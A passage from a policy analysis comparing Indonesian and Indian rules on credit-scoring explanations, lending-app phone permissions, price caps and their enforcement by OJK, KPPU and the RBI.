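Unlike Philippine lenders, Indonesian lending platforms must tell applicants why they were refused. OJK included this duty in a 2025 circular on online lending, after issuing separate rules for firms that sell credit scores. There is no public sign that OJK has punished anyone for a missing or useless explanation. The competition commission, KPPU, imposed the heaviest known penalty on the industry, in a case about interest rates.

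### Who needs a scoring licence

OJK's *Pemeringkat Kredit Alternatif* (2024), or Regulation 29, took effect on 20 December 2024. It covers companies that use anything other than loan data to describe a consumer's creditworthiness, condition or profile. These scorers need an OJK licence and at least 5 billion rupiah (about 280,000 dollars) in paid-up capital. Firms already registered had twelve months to apply for the licence. OJK's register listed eight scorers in August 2026, though firms that applied in time could still have been waiting for a licence.

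Article 56 of OJK's regulation on alternative credit scoring exempts processing of alternative data that a financial institution does independently and only for its own benefit. This can cover lenders that score applicants themselves. A law firm's summary, Makarim's *OJK Issues Long-Awaited Regulation on Alternative Credit Scoring* (2025), also mentions the exemption.

The regulation's definition of a financial institution does not name online lending platforms, but it includes "other financial services institutions". The OJK official who signs the rules for lending platforms heads supervision of that category, among others. The exemption therefore almost certainly covers a platform like JULO, which advertises its own scoring system.

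The limits of the exemption are less clear. Article 56 does not specify whether a lender's use of a model bought from a software firm counts as independent processing. Platforms also show their assessments to the people and institutions that fund the loans, so someone could argue that the scores are not only for the platform's benefit.

OJK does not appear to publish the share of scoring that falls outside Regulation 29. That share cannot be calculated from the monthly count of score requests given earlier, because there is no matching count of applicants whom lenders scored without outside help. The circular on online lending, discussed below, lets platforms buy data but bars them from outsourcing the decision on whether an applicant qualifies. The calculation that determines whether someone gets a loan is therefore probably exempt from the regulation on every licensed platform, even if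 it uses an outside score.

### What a scorer must explain

Article 2 of Regulation 29 requires scoring methods to be transparent, fair, accountable and not misleading. In its official notes, OJK defines transparency as being able to explain to users how the processing works, from input to output. Fairness includes not invading consumers' privacy and not causing discrimination.

Article 32 more specifically requires every score to be in Indonesian and "accompanied by an explanation of the Credit Score". According to the official notes, the explanation can be reasons, documents proving that the score is accurate, or both. A scorer could therefore comply by sending a lender a report on how well its model predicts default, without saying why the food-stall owner from the earlier examples scored badly.

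The explanation goes to the user of the score, who is normally the lender. Consumers can be users too, as OJK said when it announced the regulation. If the food-stall owner obtained her own score, it would have to come with an explanation. However, the regulation allows scorers to give consumers their scores but does not require it. It does require every scorer to provide a complaints channel.

Article 32 also forbids scorers to base a score on credit data, whether obtained directly or indirectly. An outside score therefore cannot reflect how many loans an applicant has open, although that would be one of the easiest reasons for her to check. Taken literally, the ban might also stop scorers from training models on past defaults, because repayment records are credit data. OJK may have meant to restrict only data about the applicant being scored, since a model needs some record of who defaulted,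 but the text does not make this distinction.

Scorers may use other data if the data are relevant, lawfully obtained and covered by the person's consent. The official notes give social media as an example of a source scorers can use without a partnership. Asking for consent may alert applicants that someone will process their data, but the regulation does not expressly require scorers to tell applicants that a machine will score them.

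The duties towards the regulator are much stronger. OJK can order a scorer to hand over documents on its model, ask it to explain the method and verify the method itself. Scorers must also:

- check the quality of their data and the adequacy of their criteria and methods;
- review their models periodically, at intervals they choose themselves;
- keep an audit trail that shows, among other things, how they used alternative data to produce scores.

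The audit trail could help an inspector investigate an old decision, although the regulation does not expressly require scorers to keep every earlier version of a model. Another clause lets scorers ask lenders for demographic data about consumers to support financial inclusion. A scorer could use this data to test whether its model underestimates women's creditworthiness, but the regulation does not specifically require that test.

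### Penalties for scorers

A scorer that supplies a score without an explanation, or withholds model documents from OJK, faces penalties ranging from a written warning to suspension, a fine of up to 1 billion rupiah (about 56,000 dollars), blacklisting of its owners and directors, and loss of its licence. OJK can impose the heavier penalties without first issuing a warning.

OJK can enforce the fairness principle in Article 2 only indirectly, because the article's principles do not appear in any of the regulation's lists of punishable breaches. If a model unfairly disadvantages women, OJK would have to find another ground for a fine, such as inadequate criteria or a breach of consumer-protection rules. It could also order the scorer in writing to correct the model. Owners or directors who ignore an OJK order can fail a reassessment of their fitness, which would bar them from such roles for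 at least three years.

A scorer that files its monthly report late pays a fine of 50,000 rupiah a day, or just under three dollars. An official can calculate that fine by counting the days, but needs judgement to decide whether an explanation is adequate.

OJK's *Daftar Tanya Jawab Lazim/Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* confirms that scorers must also comply with Indonesia's data protection law and OJK's 2023 consumer-protection regulation. Both are binding, unlike the Indonesian government's circular on AI ethics. The data protection law has its own penalties for violations. The consumer-protection regulation lets OJK supervise how financial firms design products, inform customers and handle complaints.

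### Reasons for refused applicants

OJK's Circular 19, *Penyelenggaraan Layanan Pendanaan Bersama Berbasis Teknologi Informasi* (2025), took effect on 31 July 2025. It requires a platform that finds an applicant ineligible to tell the applicant and give its reasons.

The idea that firms should explain refusals predates the circular. In notes to an earlier consumer-protection rule, OJK (2013) said that a firm need not explain a refusal if, for example, it suspects a would-be savings customer of money laundering and must not tip them off. This exception would hardly have been necessary unless firms normally had to give reasons.

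The circular does not specify what counts as a reason, so a platform could argue that a vague stock phrase is enough. A platform that bought a score from another firm would receive an explanation with it, but the circular does not expressly require the platform to pass that explanation on. The duty to give a reason also covers only refusals, so approved applicants learn the result of the assessment, the length of the loan and its cost, but not why the lender offered them a smaller loan or a higher price.

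Platforms would struggle to treat the circular as optional, because it fills in the details of ten articles of a binding regulation, OJK's *Layanan Pendanaan Bersama Berbasis Teknologi Informasi* (2024). But the circular itself sets no penalty for failing to give reasons, so any penalty would have to come from that regulation or another law.

The table compares the duties of outside scorers and lending platforms.

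| Duty | Outside scorers, under Regulation 29 | Lending platforms, under Circular 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice duty | Consent to data use, but no express notice of automated scoring | Consent and a stated purpose for data use, but no express notice of automated scoring |
| Data-category duty | No express duty to tell applicants | No express duty to tell applicants |
| Reasons duty | An explanation with each score, usually sent to the lender | Reasons to each refused applicant |
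| Supervisory explanation duty | Model documents when OJK orders them, and an audit trail | Scoring guidelines filed with OJK |

An Indonesian applicant may learn why a platform refused her without learning that a computer made the decision. The Philippine rules are almost the reverse, since they require notice that a decision is automated and disclosure of data categories, but not reasons.

The filing duty is also limited. Platforms must send OJK their scoring guidelines at least once, and again within ten working days of any change, but the circular does not require them to file the model or show that it works. It is unclear whether new weights from refitting a model count as a change to the guidelines. Guidelines that describe the method in general terms could stay the same for years while the model changes repeatedly.

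### Income rules that produce clear reasons

Some of the circular's other rules may do more to help explain decisions than the duty to give reasons, because they give lenders simple grounds for refusal. Since January 2026, individual borrowers need an average income of at least 3 million rupiah a month (about 170 dollars). They must also use their own phone and cannot have loans from more than three platforms. For consumer loans, repayments to all creditors can take up at most 30% of a borrower's income, down from 40% in 2025.

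An applicant can check reasons based on these rules without needing Shapley values. If a lender tells her repayments would take 38% of her income, she can compare the figure with her own records and object if the lender has counted a loan she already repaid.

The same rules could exclude the people alternative scoring was supposed to help. Regulation 29 is meant to reach people with little or no credit history, but the circular requires valid proof of income, such as a payslip or bank statement. A food-stall owner who takes cash may have neither, so a lender might have to refuse her before calculating a score. The list of accepted documents is open-ended, so lenders may be able to accept other evidence, such as electronic wallet records. Borrowers must also use their own phones, which could exclude women who share one with their husbands.

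### Price caps

The circular limits what a loan can cost per day, as a percentage of the amount in the contract:

| Type of loan | Up to six months | Over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Business, up to 50 million rupiah | 0.275% | 0.1% |
| Business, over 50 million rupiah | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The caps cover interest, platform fees and most other charges, so a lender cannot avoid them by renaming interest as an administration fee. Late charges have a separate cap at the same daily rates. All costs and late charges together cannot exceed the amount borrowed. The highest legal cost for a one-week loan of 100 is 2.1, so the fee of 20 in the earlier example would be far over the limit.

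Price caps can reduce approvals, as the earlier example showed, and the 30% limit on repayments complicates matters further. Suppose the food-stall owner has no other debts and wants a consumer loan of 1.8 million rupiah (about 100 dollars), and the lender charges the maximum price.

| | One repayment after four weeks | Six monthly instalments |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 151,200 rupiah | 972,000 rupiah |
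| Repayment in one month | 1,951,200 rupiah | 462,000 rupiah |
| Monthly income needed to stay within 30% | 6.5 million rupiah | 1.54 million rupiah |

If she earns 4 million rupiah a month, the lender must refuse her the four-week loan but can offer her the six-month one, which costs more than six times as much. The limit protects her from a large single repayment but may lead her to take the more expensive loan.

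The borrower might do better by asking for a business loan to buy stock, because the circular states the 30% limit only for consumer loans. The lender would still have to consider whether she could repay, and the highest cost for four weeks would be 138,600 rupiah. Because the 30% limit is stated only for consumer loans, lenders have a reason to classify them as business loans, and an inspector should check whether the money went into a business.

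### What an app can read on a phone

Circular 19 allows platforms to access only the camera, location and microphone on a user's phone. They cannot read contact lists, call logs or text messages. This ban affects both scoring and debt collection, and it rules out much of the data in the studies from India and Kenya. A borrower can still name an emergency contact, but the platform needs that person's consent and may contact them only to confirm the borrower's whereabouts, not to collect the debt.

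Despite the ban, a platform can still buy a score from an outside scorer that uses behavioural data such as telephone, utility or shopping records. Scoring may therefore shift from data that apps copy from phones to data that other companies already hold. That would make it harder for collectors to shame borrowers, but it may also make it harder for applicants to work out which data counted against them.

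### The price-fixing case

In March 2026, KPPU fined 97 online lenders, roughly the whole licensed industry, a total of 755 billion rupiah (about 43 million dollars). It gave 52 of them the minimum fine of 1 billion rupiah and fined the other 45 an average of 15.6 billion.

KPPU based the decision on Article 5 of Indonesia's 1999 competition law, which concerns price fixing, and objected in particular to the lenders' maximum interest rates, according to VOI's *Fined by the KPPU IDR 755 Billion, Fintech Industry Files an Appeal*. The industry association, AFPI, had set a common ceiling. Lenders may be free to charge less under such an agreement, but they can also infer from the ceiling roughly what their competitors are likely to charge. If they all charge the maximum, borrowers can't find a lower rate by comparing lenders.

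The industry replied that the ceiling protected borrowers and followed OJK's direction. Nailul Huda, an economist at the Indonesian research group Celios, supported the first argument in investortrust.id's *97 Perusahaan Pindar Kena Denda Rp 755 Miliar*, saying that companies set their own rates before AFPI introduced the ceiling, and that those rates tended to be higher. He thought KPPU should have looked more closely at conditions at the time.

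Lower average rates would benefit borrowers, but they would not rule out harm from price fixing. If three lenders charging 0.3%, 0.5% and 1% a day agree on a ceiling of 0.5%, the most expensive one has to cut its rate. If the cheapest one then raises its rate to the ceiling, the average still falls, from 0.6% to 0.5%, but its customers pay two-thirds more to borrow. To judge the ceiling's effect, a court would need each lender's rates before and after the agreement, and an estimate of what rates would have been without it.

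The second argument depends on what OJK told the industry. VOI reports that Adisatrya Suryo Sulisto, a deputy chair of the parliamentary commission that deals with competition, attributed the dispute to a regulatory vacuum. This is hard to reconcile with the industry's defence, because a clear order from OJK would have filled that vacuum. Both accounts could be true if OJK only gave informal encouragement, but that would give lenders a weaker legal defence than a written rule.

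OJK later introduced its own price cap, which took effect in November 2023 under *Penyelenggaraan Layanan Pendanaan Bersama Berbasis Teknologi Informasi (LPBBTI)* (2023), the predecessor of Circular 19. Because this cap comes from the regulator, lenders no longer need to agree on one among themselves. According to VOI, the industry has appealed against the fines, so KPPU's decision does not settle whether the earlier cap was lawful.

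The case also bears on how useful explanations are to borrowers. If lenders charge nearly everyone the maximum, the score determines who gets a loan but has little effect on the price. A lender could then fully explain its scoring model without telling borrowers anything useful about why their loans are expensive.

### What the authorities have punished

Apart from the KPPU case, the official actions in 2026 described earlier concerned debt collection, advertising, transparency and unlicensed lending. OJK's 43 consumer-protection fines averaged about 203 million rupiah (11,400 dollars), roughly a fifth of the smallest fine in the KPPU case. The maximum fine for a scorer under Regulation 29 equals KPPU's minimum. Losing its licence would threaten a large firm far more than any of these fines.

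There appears to be no public record of a penalty for failing to explain a score, refusing a loan without giving reasons or failing to file scoring guidelines. OJK's "transparency" cases could include such a penalty, but their details are unspecified.

### Enforcement of the explanation duties

The duties to explain are binding, but some are easier to enforce than others. Regulation 29 sets penalties for credit scorers that omit explanations or withhold documents. Circular 19 requires lending platforms to give reasons but leaves the penalty to other rules. The broader principle of fair and transparent scoring is the hardest to enforce, because Regulation 29 attaches no direct penalty to it and probably does not cover platforms' own models.

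OJK can demand documents from credit scorers, inspect their operations and verify their models, but nothing published shows how often it has done so. It receives scoring guidelines from lending platforms and is expanding its access to their transaction data, though these data leave out refused applications. An inspector who had those applications, the lenders' stated reasons and the model could rerun a sample of refusals and check whether fixing the stated problem would have changed the decision.

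Without known penalties or published inspections, there is little reason to assume that lenders comply. Officials could run a first check with little effort by collecting a few hundred refusal messages from each platform and counting the different reasons they contain. If a platform sent everyone the same sentence, it would probably not be explaining individual decisions. Comparing messages from before and after July 2025 could also show whether the circular had changed them.

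There is better evidence of compliance with the ban on reading phone data. Few of the approved Indonesian apps that Akanji and colleagues examined requested contact lists, although this may be partly due to app stores.

The income rules are harder to assess. The lending figures given earlier show that growth slowed sharply only after July 2026. If many borrowers had previously exceeded the new limits, strict compliance from January should have slowed lending early in the year. Lenders may have found enough borrowers who qualified, moved people into longer loans, classified more loans as business loans or ignored the limits. OJK could test these explanations by comparing the incomes, loan terms and stated purposes in lenders' files from 2025 and 2026.

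## Rules and enforcement in India

India's binding rules on digital lending control which phone data an app may read and how lenders disclose their prices, but they do not require lenders to tell applicants why they were refused. The RBI considered stronger duties on scoring algorithms in 2021. It returned to the subject in guidance on 3 December 2026, which mainly covers what lenders' boards and validators should know about their models.

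### The 2021 proposal for auditable algorithms

The RBI set up a working group on digital lending in January 2021 because a surge in app lending had raised concerns about business conduct and customer protection, and it released the group's report that November (RBI, 2021). The group wanted scoring algorithms to disclose their rationale, embed ethical AI and be auditable, according to *Regulating digital lending*, an article by the Indian law firm AMSShardul. The firm expected this to give consumers access to the data and analysis behind decisions about their credit, which would have come close to a duty to give reasons.

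In August 2022 the RBI sorted the working group's recommendations into three lists (*Recommendations of the Working group on Digital Lending*, 2022). It accepted the first for immediate implementation and the second in principle, pending further examination. The third needed discussion with the government and others. Under the first list, apps could not read contact lists or call logs, and lenders had to record details such as a borrower's age, occupation and income so that they assessed creditworthiness "in an auditable way". The list's sections on customer protection and technology did not require lenders to disclose or audit an algorithm.

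The RBI's *Guidelines on Digital Lending*, issued in September 2022, put the immediate list into effect, so the proposal on algorithms almost certainly did not become binding then. But the RBI had not abandoned it. A 2023 RBI report on banking, quoted by FinBox, called for underwriting algorithms to be auditable and to use "extensive, accurate and diverse data". The RBI had probably accepted the proposal in principle and postponed it.

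The rules left lenders with a duty to keep auditable records about the borrower, but not about the scoring model. An auditor could see that the food-stall owner from the earlier examples reported an income of 20,000 rupees a month, but not how much that income affected the credit score.

### The Digital Lending Directions

In May 2025, the RBI replaced the guidelines with the *Reserve Bank of India (Digital Lending) Directions, 2025*. The directions are binding because the RBI issued them under its statutory powers and they state what lenders "shall" do. They apply to banks and finance companies, including when these lend through another firm's app, and the lender is liable for everything that firm does on its behalf. They do not cover unlicensed apps.

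| Subject | What the lender must do | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data | Keep apps out of files, contact lists, call logs and telephony functions | Specific ban |
| Consent | Collect only necessary data, with explicit consent, and disclose the purpose | Principle and disclosure |
| Creditworthiness | Obtain at least the borrower's age, occupation and income before lending, and keep them for audit | Record-keeping |
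| Platforms serving several lenders | Ensure that the platform treats similar borrowers consistently and documents how it matches them | Principle and record-keeping |
| Price | Give the borrower a standard statement of key facts, including the annual cost | Price disclosure |
| Debt collection | Tell the borrower who the collector is before the collector makes contact | Specific duty |

On 28 November 2025 the RBI moved these rules into separate directions for each type of lender. The *Reserve Bank of India (Non-Banking Financial Companies – Credit Facilities) Directions, 2025*, last updated in July 2026, cover finance companies. Their requirements on creditworthiness and matching are the same in substance as those of May 2025.

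The rules on price and cancellation help people who have been offered a loan. The lender must show the borrower an annual rate that includes its fees. For the earlier loan of 10,000 rupees with a 20% fee, that rate would be about 304% if the loan lasted 30 days. The borrower also has at least one day to cancel by repaying the principal and the interest for that day, although the lender may keep a reasonable processing fee.

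### What apps may still read

India's Directions bar lending apps from reading contact lists for any purpose, including credit scoring, which avoids the ambiguity in the Philippine circular.

An app may use the camera, microphone or location once, with explicit consent, to sign up a customer or verify her identity. Using location to score her would go beyond those purposes. Kissht's prospectus lists location among the company's reasons for refusing repeat applicants, but this does not prove a breach, because a lender can also get a customer's location from her address.

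The Directions' list of prohibited phone resources ends with "etc.", so a lender and an inspector could disagree about whether it covers text messages or the names of installed apps. A cautious lender could avoid the question by asking for bank statements, as Kissht does. Bank statements are better evidence of income than text alerts, but they do not help people who deal mostly in cash.

Service providers may store only basic details such as a customer's name, address and contact information. This limits the damage if a provider misuses data, but it also means that a provider that calculates scores cannot keep the full record behind each one. No one can reconstruct and explain a decision later unless the lender keeps that record.

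### Records and matching

Lenders must record age, occupation and income, which gives an inspector something to check. But the requirement applies "before extending any loan", so it does not clearly oblige lenders to keep the same details for people they refuse. An inspector might therefore have complete files on approved borrowers and nothing to compare them with. The minimum list also omits sex and region, which the outcome tests described earlier would need.

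India's rule sets no minimum income and does not specify what proof a lender must obtain. The food-stall owner could qualify in India by stating what she earns, whereas an Indonesian platform would need documents. The Indian approach shuts out fewer informal workers but leaves lenders freer to accept unverified incomes.

The matching rule, in force since 1 November 2025, comes closest to regulating an algorithm. It applies when one platform finds borrowers for several lenders. The platform must show all matching offers, with the amount, term, annual cost and monthly repayment of each, and name the lenders that did not match. It may rank the offers only by a measure it has publicly disclosed in advance.

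The platform can use any matching method as long as it treats "similarly placed borrowers" consistently and documents the method and any changes to it. But the Directions do not define similarity. If the platform counts phone age as a relevant difference, it can show different offers to two borrowers with the same income and repayment record and still claim to be consistent. A consistent method can also be unfair, for example if it ranks everyone from a poor neighbourhood last.

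An inspector could at least compare the documented method with what the platform does by entering the same applicant twice or changing one detail at a time. The rule does not cover apps that serve a single lender, and it does not require lenders to document how they choose whom to match.

### What a refused applicant can find out

The May 2025 Directions do not require a lender to give reasons for refusing a loan, list the factors in its decision or say that a computer made it. If every lender on a platform turns the food-stall owner down, she will see their names but may not learn whether the reason was her income, her existing debts or a mistake.

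Under the consent rules, an app that asks for a borrower's bank statements has to disclose why it wants them, so she may infer that they counted in its assessment. She would learn less about data the app got elsewhere, such as from a credit bureau.

An applicant who is refused a loan may have a better claim to an explanation if the lender is a bank. In a 2003 fair-practices code, the RBI told banks to give small borrowers the main reasons for a refusal in writing, and it extended this to all loans in 2007. The corresponding code for finance companies, which make many of the loans offered through apps, did not include this duty. Two people using similar apps could therefore have different rights, and they may not have noticed which type of firm is lending to them.

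Any borrower can complain to the lender, and then to the RBI's ombudsman if the lender rejects the complaint or does not reply within 30 days. This route suits disputes about hidden fees or abusive collectors. It is less promising for a borrower who was refused a loan, because the 2021 ombudsman scheme excluded complaints about a lender's commercial judgement, and a lender could argue that refusing a loan is such a judgement.

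### The public directory of apps

Since mid-2025, lenders have had to report every app they use to the RBI, which publishes the entries in a directory on its website. Borrowers can look up which licensed lender reported an app, and they have good reason to be suspicious if it isn't listed.

The RBI publishes the entries automatically and does not verify them. Instead, a senior official at each lender, usually the chief compliance officer, must certify that the entries are correct and that the apps follow the rules, including those on phone data. The Directions forbid presenting a listing as an RBI endorsement, but many borrowers will probably read it as one.

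Certification makes it harder for a lender to blame a service provider, since a named officer has vouched for the provider's app. But it is weak evidence that the app complies, because a compliance officer who has seen only the provider's assurances might in good faith certify an app that copies contact lists.

The directory could be more useful to inspectors than to borrowers. Inspectors can download the listed apps and test them for prohibited permissions, and they can search app stores for lending apps that no lender has reported.

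### From credit models to all models

In August 2024, the RBI published a draft, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* (2024), which covered models for selecting borrowers, scoring them and setting prices. After the FREE-AI committee reported in 2025, the RBI widened the scope to all types of models and published a new draft in June 2026, allowing a month for comments (RBI, 2026).

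The final guidance applies to banks, credit bureaus and finance companies of every size, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*. A lender is accountable for the results of any model it uses, including one it bought. Its board should approve a framework for managing models, and a board committee should approve the highest-risk models. The final version matches the June draft on all these points.

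EconoTimes does not mention explainability thresholds, fairness assessments or disclosure to customers. The draft covered all three, but the RBI could have changed those provisions before December, so the account of them below describes only the draft.

### Validation and old decisions

Under the Reserve Bank of India's draft, someone independent of a model's developers and users should validate the model before use, after any modification and periodically. The validator should examine the data, assumptions, design and performance. A certificate from the seller does not replace this check under either the draft or the final guidance.

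This could change how lenders buy scores. Under the draft, a lender's contract with a seller should give the lender enough documentation to validate the model, and should allow the RBI to audit it. A seller that supplies only a score would not meet that standard. But if a seller discloses too little, the draft says the lender should identify the resulting risks and limit them, for instance by restricting how it uses the model. This is less strict than the United Arab Emirates' rule on outside models.

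The scheme is harder to apply to models that are refitted often. If each of Kissht's monthly updates counted as a material change, the company would have to repeat validation and approval twelve times a year. The draft lets each lender define what is material, so a lender could set the threshold high enough to exclude routine updates. Many small changes might then add up to a very different model without new validation or approval.

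The draft would make old decisions easier to reconstruct. Under the draft, lenders should log each version of a model and keep retired models in their inventory, with documentation, for at least ten years. For AI models, the documentation should make results reproducible. To reconstruct a decision, the lender would also need the applicant's old data, but the draft does not set a period for keeping refused applications.

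### Explainability thresholds that lenders set

Under the draft, each lender should decide how explainable its AI models have to be and set a higher threshold for models that significantly affect customers. A model that approves or refuses loans would probably qualify. If a model can't be fully explained, the lender may still use it with extra safeguards, such as more frequent validation, checks on its results before use and limits on where it applies.

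Lenders could interpret the draft very differently. One might require its model to give the three main reasons for every refusal, and test whether correcting them would change the result. Another might only require its data scientists to name the features that matter most across all applicants. This would not explain why a particular applicant was refused, but the draft does not clearly rule it out.

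Under the draft, outputs should be explainable "to the extent required for the business process", which depends on other rules. A bank that must give applicants its main reasons in writing needs a reason for each person it refuses. A finance company without that duty could argue that its process requires much less. Because the Digital Lending Directions don't require lenders to give reasons, they could weaken the draft's explainability standard.

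The RBI's draft guidance on model risk management expects every lender to set an explainability threshold, but each lender defines its own, and those that cannot meet it in full can use safeguards. The requirement is therefore less strict than DSCI's *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), by an Indian data-security industry body, suggests in calling explainability "a hard requirement".

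### Checks for bias

Under the RBI's draft guidance on model risk management, lenders should check whether a model could treat some groups of customers unfairly, assess its fairness, and recalibrate or redesign it if necessary. The draft also suggests using simpler models or fewer features to reduce the risk. All About Fintech's *RBI's Draft Model Risk Management Guidance* notes that the draft sets no numerical limit on bias and prescribes no testing method.

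The freedom to choose a fairness measure matters because these measures conflict, as the earlier comparison of city and village applicants showed. A lender could make either of the two credit scores in that example pass by choosing the measure after seeing the results. The RBI could prevent this by requiring lenders to choose their measure in advance and report the others as well. It would not have to impose a single definition of fairness.

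The chairman of the State Bank of India, C. S. Setty, also warned in November 2026 that biased AI could exclude rural, small and first-time borrowers. He said bank boards were responsible for preventing this, according to Rediff's *SBI Chairman Urges Financial Inclusion In AI Lending Systems* (2026). Lenders have the fewest repayment records for these borrowers, so a fairness assessment based only on approved loans could miss their exclusion.

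### Disclosure and human override

The draft says that for models with an "interface with customers", the lender should tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, explain its limitations and let them switch to human assistance. This plainly covers a chatbot, but it may not cover a scoring model that runs in the background after someone submits a form, so the draft does not reliably require notice for credit decisions. DSCI describes the requirement more broadly, reporting that the draft makes disclosure to customers mandatory when AI drives financial decisions.

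Human assistance may also make little difference. A staff member can assist the food-stall owner by helping her complete her application, without having any power to change the result.

Under the oversight provisions, a lender's staff should be able to override a model or switch it off, and should periodically review its decisions for anomalies. The final guidance keeps these controls and warns against relying too heavily on automated results. None of this entitles an applicant to have someone reconsider her case. If a lender approves loans within seconds, its staff probably review only a sample of decisions, which may not include hers.

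### What "should" means

The draft uses "should" for what lenders are to do, where the Digital Lending Directions use "shall". EconoTimes also uses "should" in describing the final version. The draft cites no statutory power and describes its purpose as assisting lenders, and the Directions prevail wherever the two conflict. The RBI would therefore find it difficult to punish a lender merely for departing from the guidance.

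Supervisory guidance can still influence lenders without being binding. RBI inspectors can ask a lender why it has not validated its scoring model, and few lenders would want to answer that validation was not required. Inspectors can also hold a lender to the thresholds its own board approved. If a lender's policy requires three reasons for each refusal and its system produces none, inspectors can identify the breach without settling what explainability means in general.

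The guidance may also influence binding rules. The RBI has said that more requirements for AI models could follow, but has given no timetable. In July 2026 it also proposed a framework for data quality and for sharing data with third parties, under which each lender would have a board-level data committee (ANI, 2026, *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs*). Better data would prevent some wrongful refusals, including those caused by confusing one applicant with another.

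A refused borrower benefits from this only indirectly. Her lender may find and fix a fault in its model, and under the draft the lender's complaints system should handle grievances about models that deal with consumers. Under the draft, lenders are also not to use "any model that harms consumer". Taken literally, that could cover wrongful refusals, but every scoring model wrongly refuses some borrowers, so the sentence is too broad to decide a particular case.

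### The data protection Act

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives borrowers more specific rights. A lender that relies on a borrower's consent must tell her what data it wants and for what purpose. She can ask for a summary of the data it holds and have errors corrected. If a lender is likely to use her data to make a decision that affects her, it must make sure the data are complete, accurate and consistent.

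These rights could help the food-stall owner discover that a lender had attributed another person's loans to her. She could not use them to find out how much those loans had counted in the lender's decision, because the Act contains no right to an explanation of an automated decision. However, the rules made under the Act require firms that the government designates as significant to check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights.

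The government published those rules in November 2025 and gave firms until May 2027 to prepare for most of the duties. In August 2026 the RBI nonetheless urged finance companies to comply with the Act and the digital lending rules, according to *RBI seeks NBFC feedback on revolving credit rules* (Sen, 2026). Until the main duties begin, borrowers have to rely mostly on the consent provisions in the Directions.

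### What the RBI has punished

The RBI can cancel a finance company's registration or order it to stop lending, and it has done both to companies that lend through apps. These are prominent cases, not a complete list:

| Date | Company | Main grounds | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | PC Financial Services, which ran the Cashbean app | Breaches of outsourcing and identity-check rules, excessive charges, and use of official logos in debt collection | Registration cancelled |
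| May 2022 | Five finance companies that lent through other firms' apps | Breaches of outsourcing and fair-practice rules, excessive interest and harassment | Registrations cancelled |
| Mid-2024 | Star Finserv and Polytex | Outsourcing of core decisions, including credit appraisal | Registrations cancelled |
| October 2024 | Navi Finserv, DMI Finance and two microfinance lenders | Excessive interest rates and margins, among other breaches | New lending stopped; orders lifted by January 2025 |

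The case against Star Finserv and Polytex is the closest to credit scoring. Both had handed over decisions that a licensed lender is supposed to make itself. The RBI only had to show that another firm had made the decisions, not that they were wrong or unexplained. The new guidance rests on the same principle, since a lender that is responsible for a model it buys cannot leave the judgement entirely to the seller.

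None of these orders was based on a failure to explain a score. A less publicised order might have been, but that is unlikely because finance companies have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions.

The October 2024 orders show that regulators can enforce more than precise bans. India has no general cap on finance companies' interest rates, so the RBI had to judge that these lenders' prices were excessive. It could do so because lenders record their rates and funding costs, and inspectors can compare them. The orders also hurt the lenders far more than a small fine would have, because a lender that cannot make new loans loses business every day. An equally vague standard for explanations would be harder to apply without similar records of what lenders tell rejected applicants.

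### Are the Indian rules enforced?

The Digital Lending Directions are binding, which is the first condition for enforcement. The sanctions show that the RBI has examined some digital lenders closely and is willing to remove them from the market. But most of those sanctions predate the 2025 Directions, and they mainly concern outsourcing, prices and collection, so they are weaker evidence that the RBI checks the newer duties on matching borrowers with lenders and recording how a platform does it.

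The RBI also relies on the industry to supervise itself. Compliance officers certify the apps. Prokerala's *RBI seeks NBFC feedback on revolving credit rules* (2026) reports that, at a meeting in August 2026, the RBI described self-regulatory bodies as the industry's first line of defence. Such bodies can spread good practice quickly, but their members fund them and may prefer not to expose one another.

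Complaint figures do not show whether lenders have changed their conduct. *RBI enforces new rules* (Sen, 2026) reports that complaints against finance companies rose by 43.54% in the year to March 2026, from about 43,900 to 62,962. The total includes all types of finance company and grievance. It could have risen because lenders behaved worse, because they made more loans or because more borrowers learned how to complain.

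The ban on reading phone data would be the easiest rule to test. The RBI could list the permissions each app requests beside its entry in the directory. This would verify the part of each lender's certificate that matters most to borrowers whose families might get calls from collectors.

The model guidance is too recent to have an enforcement record. The first useful evidence would be the thresholds that lenders' boards adopt and whether inspectors compare them with actual decisions. A count of lenders that have approved a framework would not show whether they follow it. The RBI would learn more by asking each lender's staff to produce the main reason for each refusal in a sample of past decisions.

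## Why some rules are enforced and others are not

Regulators in all three countries have punished lenders, but apparently never for failing to explain a score or for using an unfair model. These breaches can be much harder to prove than a missing licence. That difficulty is only part of the explanation, because regulators have also left some easily checked rules unenforced.

### What a regulator must see

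| Breach | Evidence needed | Who can observe it | Cost of checking | Known sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited permission request | The app's list of permissions | Anyone with the app | Very low | Philippines, alongside other grounds |
| Threatening message | The message and a link between its sender and the lender | The borrower and her contacts | Moderate to high | Philippines and India |
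| Unlawful price | Contracts and payment records | Borrowers and inspectors | Low for a fixed cap, higher for a vague limit | India, and Indonesia for an agreement between lenders |
| Missing licence | The official register and proof of who runs the app | Anyone, though the owner may be hidden | Low to spot, high to trace the owner | Philippines and Indonesia |
| Missing explanation | The app's notice or its refusal messages | Applicants and test users | Low to see whether one exists, high to check that it is true | None known |
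| Unfair model | Decisions and repayments by group | Only the lender and inspectors with its records | High | None known |

Requesting a prohibited permission is the easiest breach to prove, because every Android app contains a file, called a manifest, that lists the permissions it can request. Akanji and colleagues used AI models to translate each country's rules into lists of prohibited permissions, then automatically compared the lists with the manifests. The translation took less than two minutes per regulation, while experts had needed several hours per country to do it by hand.

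A borrower notices a threat at once, but the regulator still has to connect it to a lender. SEC commissioner Rogelio Quevedo complained that people can easily get several SIM cards and use them to harass debtors. He proposed requiring a valid explanation from anyone who owns five or more, according to Fintech News Philippines' *SEC Receives Over 3300 Complaints Against Unregistered Lenders*.

Even a rule that is easy to check can go unenforced if regulators don't check it. About half of the approved Philippine apps in Akanji and colleagues' study requested prohibited permissions, and officials could have found these requests before approving the apps. The researchers concluded that regulators probably do not check manifests systematically when they license lenders or renew licences. Official registers also lack a digital fingerprint of each app's file, so outsiders cannot tell whether borrowers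 are downloading the version that a regulator reviewed.

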